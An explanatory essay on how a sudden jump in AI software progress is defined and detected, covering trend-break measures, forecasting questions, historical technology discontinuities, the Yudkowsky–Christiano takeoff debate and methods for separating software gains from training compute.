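# Whether AI software progress jumped before 2025, and how a break in the trend is detected

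## What would count as a sudden jump in AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve when developers train them with more computing power, and when developers find methods that yield a more capable system from the same computing power. Researchers call the second source software progress, or algorithmic progress. It depends more on ideas and data than on factories and power stations, so in principle it could speed up very quickly, and forecasters have asked whether it would produce a sudden break in the trend of AI capabilities before 2025. The obvious year to check is 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. These are language models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Whether 2024 brought a break depends a good deal on how a break is defined, and existing definitions differ.

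Evaluators usually measure trends in AI capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for scoring models. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench is a set of repairs to real software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites figures from the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, showing that the best score rose in a single year by 67.3 percentage points on SWE-bench and 48.9 on GPQA. Once the best models all score near the maximum, as they now do on MMLU, the benchmark is saturated and evaluators can no longer use it to tell those models apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months of their introduction.

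A gain of 67 points in a year on one benchmark is not necessarily a sudden jump, because a benchmark covers a limited band of difficulty, and steady progress through that band can produce a slow start, a steep climb and a flat end. To measure longer trends, Ho and colleagues therefore put many models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is one such scale and gives each model a single score. Another long-run measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration in 2024. Plots of either measure usually follow frontier models, which were the most capable, or close to it, when they were released.

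Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, is the standard measure of input. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. Examples include the change from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, as well as the arrival of reasoning models. A plot of capability against time combines the effects of better software and more training compute, so a sudden rise could come from a new idea or from a company spending ten times as much on its latest model.

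### Three shapes with one name

People use the word "discontinuous" for at least three patterns. In a jump, the level of the trend rises once. If the old rate then resumes, a plot shows two parallel lines with a gap between them. In a slope change, the rate changes and stays changed, so the plot shows a kink but no gap, and the new line gradually moves away from the old one. The third pattern is smooth growth that keeps speeding up, with no gap or kink to mark when it began. "Break" is a convenient word for a jump, a slope change or both.

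The three can look alike at first. Suppose an index stands at 122 and has long risen by 8 points a year.

| Time from now | Old trend | Jump of 8 points | Rate doubles to 16 a year | Rate keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 130 | 122 | 122 |
| 6 months | 126 | 134 | 130 | 128 |
| 1 year | 130 | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| 2 years | 138 | 146 | 154 | 170 |
| 3 years | 146 | 154 | 170 | 218 |

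In the last column, the rate starts at 8 points a year and grows by 16 each year. After one year all three histories stand at 138, so a forecaster who has only that new score cannot tell them apart. After three years the jump is still 8 points above the old trend, while the doubled rate is 24 points above it and the accelerating curve 72. The three histories differ most in later years, for which the forecaster does not yet have scores.

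The usual example of the third shape is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises along with the level. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives world output over the past 10,000 years as an example. In AI, the possible cause is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which then produces better AI systems. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, discusses this loop in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can). It says the loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but would seem much like one to people if the growth rate rose fast enough.

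The distinction affects what people should prepare for. AI Impacts suggests that one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, as does a single deployment event on which a great deal depends. A rival a few months behind is much worse off if a jump occurs in those months. But the lack of a jump is little reassurance if growth keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that a software feedback loop could bring very dangerous capabilities before safeguards are ready, and adds that its analysis does not depend on a jump.

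The shape of a plot also depends on its vertical axis. A time horizon that doubles every seven months curves upwards like the third shape if the axis is in minutes, but forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no natural scale to settle which axis is right. A small step in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, and the intervals of the ECI depend on modelling assumptions, much as those of IQ do. The problem is worst for the third shape, because smoothly stretching an axis can straighten a curve or bend a line but cannot remove a true gap or kink, only change its size.

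A usable definition of a sudden jump in AI progress has to be based on size, meaning how far above the earlier trend a new model lands. The mathematical definition of a discontinuity doesn't help. A function is discontinuous at a given moment if its values just before or after that moment do not approach its value at the moment itself. Checking this requires observations arbitrarily close together, but frontier models come out weeks or months apart. One can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of scores on different dates, so a series of releases never shows a literal discontinuity. If one instead plots the best score achieved so far, which stays flat between records and steps up at each one, then every record is a discontinuity, even one that beats its predecessor by a tenth of a point.

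### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, which went looking for sudden progress in the history of technology, expresses the size as time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* takes the progress since the last data point, works out how many years that progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed:

size in years = (new score − last score) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last score

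The invented index rises 8 points a year. The last record was 126, set six months ago, so the trend predicts 130 today, and a new model scores 138. The gain of 12 points would take a year and a half at the old rate. It took half a year, so the jump is worth one year of progress. When the last record is exactly on the trend line, as it is here, the jump can also be found by dividing the new score's distance above the prediction by the yearly rate. Here that is 8 points divided by 8 points a year, or one year.

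This measure is useful because it applies to anything with a trend. It converts index points and minutes of working time into years, so they can be compared. But it depends on several choices, some of which matter a lot.

The size of a jump depends partly on the starting point. AI Impacts measures from the last data point rather than from a fitted line. If the last record had been 124, a little below trend, the same new model would represent a jump of a year and a quarter. Under this rule, if a field stalls for a century and then makes up exactly that century of progress at once, the jump has a size of zero, which is sensible.

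Another choice is the shape of the earlier trend. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts picked the shape by judgement, usually linear or exponential. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time on an exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic one. When data are sparse or erratic, the trend line is uncertain, so a point far from it may not be surprising. AI Impacts therefore reserved "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend. It also excluded measures that start from zero, because any increase from zero counts as infinitely many years of progress, even one as trivial as the first scooter of a new brand. An AI ability that no earlier model had at all would raise the same difficulty.

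Changes in slope fit this scheme awkwardly. When progress seems to have entered a faster mode, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point, because it takes two surprising records in a row to change the expected rate. Suppose the invented index doubles its rate to 16 points a year, and a new model comes out once a year. The first two models each count as a jump of about one year, but the third does not count as a jump because 16 points a year is now the expected rate. The lasting change is therefore recorded as two small jumps. The investigation noted marked changes of rate separately, but its headline counts of discontinuities leave them out.

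AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it equaled at least ten years of earlier progress, and large if it equaled at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit trends that run for centuries, but they suit computing much less well, as AI Impacts' own treatment of chess illustrates. One of its pages gives a 2007 step in chess programs' ratings, worth a bit over five years of progress, as an example of a discontinuity, while its later investigation lists chess among the trends with no jump above ten years. For the time horizon, ten years of doubling every seven months is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. After a model with a half-hour horizon, the next would count as a substantial jump only if it could handle tasks that take a person some 36 working years. Years of earlier progress are a good unit for recent AI, but a ten-year threshold is close to useless there.

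### Other tests that forecasters wrote down

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, has a question that measures surprise directly. Tamay's *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* tracks the forecasts on a second Metaculus question, Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016). That question defines parity as success in an exam. According to the terms reproduced in Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science, and they design the questions to favour the students.

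Tamay's test is whether the odds of parity at least triple within some two-month period. *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, gives the full rule. The odds, p/(1 − p) for a probability p, must at least triple in both the community's forecast and Metaculus's own. A rise from 60% to 81.8% is enough, because the odds go from 1.5 to 4.5. When 526 people had answered, the community put the chance of such a tripling at 80%. The Manifold copy later stood at 76% and was still open. These forecasts are probably high partly because the tripling can happen in any two-month period before the closing date.

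An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to choose a benchmark or fit a trend. Forecasters consider whatever evidence they find relevant, and a large change in their views fits the ordinary meaning of "surprise". But forecasts can miss a jump in capability or shift without one. A jump that everyone expected would leave the odds unchanged. The parity forecast has already reached 96%, so a rise to 98.6% would triple the odds. That might happen in a month with little AI news if a handful of forecasters updated old answers.

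The Manifold market *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)*, where users bet play money, defined a jump by capability. It would resolve YES if less than a year passed between an AI first succeeding more than half the time on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes and an AI doing the same on tasks of one to four hours. METR then moved to reporting a single time horizon for each model, so the market's creator replaced each range with its geometric mean, which is 30 minutes for the first (the square root of 15 × 60) and two hours for the second. An updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29 minutes in October 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 passed two hours about ten months later, in August 2025, so the market resolved YES. The 29 minutes fell just short of the 30-minute threshold, but a later starting date would only have shortened the interval.

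The third definition is a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with gains from software. This would occur if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had over the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The definition comes from a 2025 pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, how likely such an acceleration was. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

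Effective compute grows by multiplication, so a threefold speedup means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. All three shapes of jump can meet the definition: a tripled rate that lasts two years, a smooth acceleration that adds up to the same progress in that time, or a single jump worth four years of earlier progress, if the old rate supplies the other two years. Applying the definition also requires deciding when two very different models are equally capable. METR used a hypothetical panel of experts that judges the models' relative economic value, but saw signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

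### One history, different verdicts

The Manifold market counted a fourfold increase in the time horizon within 12 months as a "sudden jump". At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, that increase takes 14 months, so progress only had to be about a sixth faster to qualify. Between October 2024 and August 2025, progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before, and the time horizon grew about fourfold in ten months.

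The same history looks unremarkable on AI Impacts' measure. Going from 29 minutes to two hours is slightly more than two doublings, or a little over 14 months of progress at the earlier rate. It took ten months, so the time horizon moved about four months ahead of its old trend, far below the threshold of ten years. The speedup of 1.4 times is also well short of METR's threshold of 3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports the same 40% acceleration for the time horizon, which is unsurprising because both figures are based on METR's measurements. It reports a larger acceleration for the ECI, 90% from April 2024. Even at that rate, two years would bring less than four years' worth of earlier progress, and the survey's definition requires six. The comparison is loose because a point on the ECI is not a fixed amount of effective compute, but the gap is too wide for that to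 matter much.

So people who disagree about whether AI progress suddenly jumped in 2024–25 may agree on the data and simply be using different thresholds. The market's creator set a threshold slightly above the existing trend, while AI Impacts set one that almost nothing in AI could meet. The size and shape of the change are better evidence of a break in the trend than the result of any one test, which depends on where the threshold was set.

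None of these tests depends on what caused the progress, either. A large enough rise in spending on computers could satisfy all of them without any new ideas. Participants in METR's survey thought a marked acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, though, and expected any speed-up to come mostly from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its first, general round. Forecasters who care about software have to include the cause in the terms of their questions. For example, one Manifold market on a software intelligence explosion before 2040 resolves NO if it is unclear whether AI-automated software research was a major cause of rapid progress.

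A test for a jump in software alone also needs an earlier rate of software progress to compare against, and that rate is uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Suppose it fell tenfold in some year. That would be 3.3 years of progress if the earlier rate was twofold a year, but only about seven months of progress, and so a slowdown, if the earlier rate was fiftyfold.

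## How likely did a sudden jump look before 2025?

Before 2025, forecasters could estimate the chance of a sudden jump in AI from how often other technologies had jumped and how the best scores on AI benchmarks had changed. Neither gave much reason to expect an enormous jump within a few years, though both showed that large surprises do happen. Many people gave more weight to arguments about how AI differs from other technologies, but they disagreed sharply about those arguments.

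### Jumps in the history of technology

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts assembled the largest collection of historical cases. They gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, then looked for data on something each advance should have affected, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. They counted the jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress and those equal to at least a hundred, and noted which were robust.

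| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

Grace (2020) traced the 14 jumps in the last row to ten events, since one event can move several trends. The most extreme was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts estimated that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

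Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a more typical case. In 1986 the warmest known superconductor worked at around 30 kelvin, and the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new compound reached more than 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, so the rate changed too. The combination seems to be common. AI Impacts noticed a sharp change of rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow. But Grace described it as a quick observation that needed checking, and part of the overlap may come from the method, which can record a lasting change of rate as one or two jumps.

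These figures don't measure how often an ordinary technology jumps, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They searched Google Images for abrupt graphs and, according to the magazine Discover, offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. The figure of 12 trends in 38 also covers very long histories. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, though that average depends heavily on how many poorly documented centuries one includes.

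Besides chess, the only AI trend in the collection was the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The error rate had no jump of ten years or more either, but this is weak evidence that progress was smooth, because the researchers had only two years of earlier results.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. Its author judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 19 discontinuities looked big, which is 24% of the list. The author guessed that a third of those 12 would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, or 8% of the list. The author made these judgements mostly from reading Wikipedia articles, and admits that someone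 interested in jumps may see too many of them.

The same author then guessed, from forecasting experience, that AI had a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point and that, if it was going to have one, the chance of it coming in any given year was perhaps 2%. Together these give about a 3% chance in any given five years. This estimate, one of the few explicit ones from the time, is for a jump worth a century of earlier progress. A jump worth one or two years could have been far more likely, but the historical work provides almost no evidence about jumps that small.

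### Records on AI benchmarks

Smaller surprises are easier to study in benchmark records. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) estimates how large the next record on a benchmark is likely to be. The paper starts with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because AI benchmarks have few records each while popular games have dozens. Across 1,731 speedrunning records, improvements shrank in a regular way as records accumulated. The paper then fits a similar model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks up to November 2021. All the benchmarks measure accuracy, precision or error on a scale from 0 to 100%.

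The model measures improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the error rate. On this scale, cutting errors from 2% to 1% counts about as much as cutting them from 50% to 33%. If L is the log-odds of the record error rate and t is the number of the record, the model is

log(Lₜ − Lₜ₊₁) = α + β log t + random error

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the improvement. The constant α sets the typical size of the first improvement and varies between benchmarks. The slope β sets how fast improvements shrink. Erdil and Sevilla estimated it at about −0.57, so the typical improvement falls by about a third each time the number of records doubles. With their average α, the typical first improvement would lower an error rate of 50% to about 45%, while the typical tenth improvement would lower the same 50% only to about 48.6%.

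Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by predicting the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. They could not tell whether improvements shrink along a power law, as in this formula, or exponentially.

The random error matters more than the average for judging how likely a jump was. Its standard deviation was around 1 on the logarithmic scale, so about 95% of improvements should be between a seventh of the typical size and seven times it. Roughly 2% of the model's predictions were off by a factor of seven or more. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that improvements ten times the recent size happen at most about once in 50, which makes sudden large improvements rare but does not rule them out.

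At a rate of one in 50, about 30 of the 1,552 improvements would be very large. These would be rare on any one benchmark, but a forecaster should have expected one somewhere in the field eventually, even with no break in AI as a whole. Such an improvement need not be dramatic. One ten times the size of the typical tenth improvement would cut an error rate from 50% to about 36%.

The model also gives the size of the next record but not its date, so its results can't be converted into years of progress. It leaves out changes in slope because Erdil and Sevilla saw only a few speedruns switch from slow to fast progress, too few to model. Their work was better evidence about jumps on single benchmarks than about a lasting acceleration.

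### Arguments about what makes AI different

The best-known dispute over jumps in AI is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. It has roots in a 2008 debate in which Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI would arrive gradually, as the Industrial Revolution had (recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) made a new case for gradual change, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in a long written exchange. They focused mainly on the approach to AI far more capable than people, and neither had a particular year in mind, but most of the mechanisms they discussed could also produce smaller jumps.

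Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build it earlier. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would itself transform the world. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have made enormous profits by spending half as much six months earlier on a weaker AI. Christiano therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

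Yudkowsky accepted that there are always precursors but denied that they have a proportional effect. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added only a little to existing AI technology, but Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend in Go.

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to a lack of earlier competition. Individual programmers had worked on computer Go until a large laboratory took it up, and even then the jump was equivalent to only a few years of progress. He argued that where many well-funded teams compete, they have already made the easy gains, and further progress comes from many small innovations. A single project may still jump ahead when it adopts a technique that others already know, but the best result in the field should not. As Christiano acknowledged, this argument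 is weaker for a new method that has received little investment, because such methods are easier to improve than those that have received a lot.

Historical cases offer some support for the idea that progress is smoother on the things people are trying hardest to improve. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures close to the product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day. Eleven of the 16 features had a jump equal to at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, compared with none of the six measures close to the purpose, though six is a small sample.

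One argument for a sudden jump is that general intelligence may depend on one or a few missing insights, and AI will leap ahead when somebody finds them. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants, so he infers that a fairly small change in design can produce a very large change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build them. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should adopt a useful kind of generality as early as they can, while it is still weak. AI Impacts added that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to the individual brain. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because the result of evolution shows that such designs exist, whatever it was selecting for.

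AI Impacts also doubted that a simple idea would imply a jump, since people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. In a further discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger objected to this kind of reasoning. He said that whether a much better algorithm exists is a fact about the world, and he did not see how the usual effect of innovations bears on it. He seems right about that, but the record of past innovations is still some evidence about how likely people are to find such an algorithm all at once. A later essay, *Foom and Doom 1*, concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made many years earlier, though it gives counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases.

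**Thresholds.** Steady progress in one quantity can cause an abrupt change in another. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average, but grows if each leads to 1.001. Similarly, aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners, and AI Impacts recorded a jump of 351 years' progress in the speed of delivering a military payload across the Atlantic.

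The main objection is economic. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but there is no clear sign that cost-effectiveness did. For AI, this is a better argument against a sudden jump in economic value than against one in benchmark scores, which usually don't account for cost.

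**Unused hardware.** A new method might arrive when far more computing power is available than it needs, so that developers could scale it up at once. AI Impacts describes a case where finding a good design takes more computing power than training it, and training takes more than running it, so whoever finds the design could run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that those copies would replace slightly worse software already running on the same machines, so if the new design is only a little better, the result is only a little better too. Spare hardware can therefore magnify a jump that has another cause, but it is hard to see how it would create one. The same goes for simply making a system bigger. If developers could make large gains that way at low cost, they would already be doing it, unless a new method had only just made it worthwhile.

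AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing, though it called the matter an open question. When it published its review, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. In a 2020 update, it reported that jumps were more common than Grace had thought, though still not very common. This weakened several of the replies, which relied on jumps being rare.

The dispute produced few predictions about the years before 2025. Christiano expected AI coding tools to become steadily more valuable, with their income perhaps doubling every year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. He allowed for a jump without predicting when it would come, and Christiano complained that this view was hard to test.

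They did agree on one test, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he had given the outcome about twice the probability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result is little evidence for or against a leap in ability, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve.

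### How progress can be fast without a jump

AI that improves AI is mainly a reason to expect acceleration, though it is often given as a reason to expect a jump. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from mediocre to great at improving itself in perhaps a month, or even an hour. Christiano pictured a longer build-up, in which AI at some point makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. Another doubling might then take six months, the next three, and so on. AI Impacts was sceptical of both, since feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

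Forethought later modelled the loop for software alone, with the amount of computer hardware fixed. The loop starts with AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. They find better software, so the same computers can run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

Which force is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of efficiency adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows how long each doubling would take in a simple version of such a model, with made-up values of r and a first doubling that takes six months.

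| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Fifth | 96 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |

Software becomes 32 times as efficient in about 17 months if r is 2, but takes more than 15 years to do so if r is 0.5, with no gap or kink in the trend in either case.

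To judge which case is realistic, Forethought compared how fast software had recently improved with how fast the number of researchers working on it had grown. It estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between about eight months for training and about four for running the models. The training figure has a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Software seemed to be improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. In that case, Forethought argues, the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

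Two bottlenecks could prevent this. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. Forethought expects both to slow the loop but not necessarily to stop it, because better software also reduces the computing power that experiments and training runs need. Researchers also made the past gains while their supply of computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research effort in the model may have come from larger experiments. If so, r would be lower with hardware fixed.

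Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion with a model that includes growth in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. That change would be gradual in the mathematical sense but extremely fast for people living through it.

Neither model gave a strong reason to expect a break before 2025. Forethought's full loop needs AI that can run the whole research process, and in March 2025 Forethought still said AI systems struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks. Partial automation could speed up research earlier, but researchers did not yet have good measurements of how much it did.

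## How are gains from better software separated from gains from more compute?

To tell whether software progress jumped, a forecaster has to estimate how much of a new model's gain came from extra training compute and subtract that amount.

Researchers usually express software gains as equivalent increases in compute. The standard measure of software progress is how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls. If developers could now reach some capability with a tenth of the training compute they needed in 2022, their software would be ten times as efficient. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a chosen base year. With that tenfold gain, a model trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP would have an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2022 terms, so it should be about as capable as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and 2022 methods.

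Training compute is easier to track than algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for compute, but a range of two- to sixfold a year for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the two rates suggests that effective compute could be growing tenfold to thirtyfold a year.

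### Early estimates

The simplest approach is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 by rebuilding published models. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the idea to text. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

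L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The paper represents better software by letting each parameter and each piece of text count for more each year, at a constant exponential rate. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the two rates together give the growth of effective compute. The paper found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, or fell about 2.8-fold a year.

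Compute and software have both improved steadily, so the newest models also tend to be the largest, and a regression has little information to separate the two effects. This fit also assumed that all developers had equally good software on any given date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, by the same lead author, accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could throw the estimate off by a large factor, perhaps as much as nine.

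### Reading software progress off frontier models

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper with the common scale for models and benchmarks, Ho and colleagues tried to get round the problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. Their equation is

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks, and F is its training compute. The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the part of capability that compute does not explain, which is taken as a measure of software quality. C is on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

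Ho and colleagues first estimated k. Developers often release several sizes of a model at once, trained with the same algorithms and data. Since the software is the same within a family, differences in capability should come from compute alone, and k is the slope of a line through the family's scores. The researchers had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. At that value, doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units of capability and a tenfold increase adds about 0.39.

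With k fixed, they calculated b for each model as C − k ln F and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply F by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. So their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

For comparison, training compute that grows fivefold a year adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. The same paper puts total frontier progress at 0.55 units a year, so compute and software would have contributed about equally.

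The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three families give different slopes:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A lower k means that compute contributes less, so more of the gain is attributed to software. Each unit of b is also equivalent to more compute. Together these effects widen the range of estimates for software progress, which runs from none to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

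The same method works for a single new model. Suppose a successor has three times the training compute of its predecessor and scores 0.5 units higher. With k at 0.168, compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.185 units, and the method attributes the other 0.315 to software. A gain of 0.5 units from compute alone would have taken 19.6 times the compute. Dividing that by the threefold increase actually used gives 6.5, so better software was equivalent to a 6.5-fold increase in compute.

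| k | Gain from compute | Gain from software | Software gain as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.37 | about 21 |
| 0.168 | 0.185 | 0.315 | about 6.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.28 | about 4 |

The method can detect a jump even though the answers in the last column vary fivefold, because the software gain varies much less in capability units and hardly at all in years. Dividing each software gain by the yearly rise in b for the same k gives 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 years, so this successor represents about one year of software progress whichever slope is right. If it came out a year after its predecessor, software was on trend, and if it came out after three months, software jumped about nine months ahead of trend.

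This works because an error in k affects the old trend and the new model about equally, as long as compute grew at roughly its usual pace. It fails for a training run of unusual size. For example, if a successor used 30 times the compute and gained 0.8 units, the estimate of software progress would be about half a year with the Llama 2 slope but a full year with the Llama 3.1 slope.

When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models with known compute instead of from families, the frontier figure fell to 2.7-fold a year. This probably understates software progress because newer models have both more compute and better software. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold a year. They also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found rates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold.

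The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, applied this last approach to another set of capability scores in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The estimated gain was about 60-fold a year as a weighted average across capability levels, while the median was 16-fold. "Catch-up" means that these lines track how little compute later developers need to reproduce an ability that somebody already has. That may be much easier than reaching the ability for the first time, so very fast catch-up is weak evidence of fast software progress at the frontier.

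### Gains that depend on scale

The equation for C holds only if a better method is worth the same multiple of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In that case, better software moves the whole line up on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, without tilting it. But some methods may raise k, which makes the line steeper.

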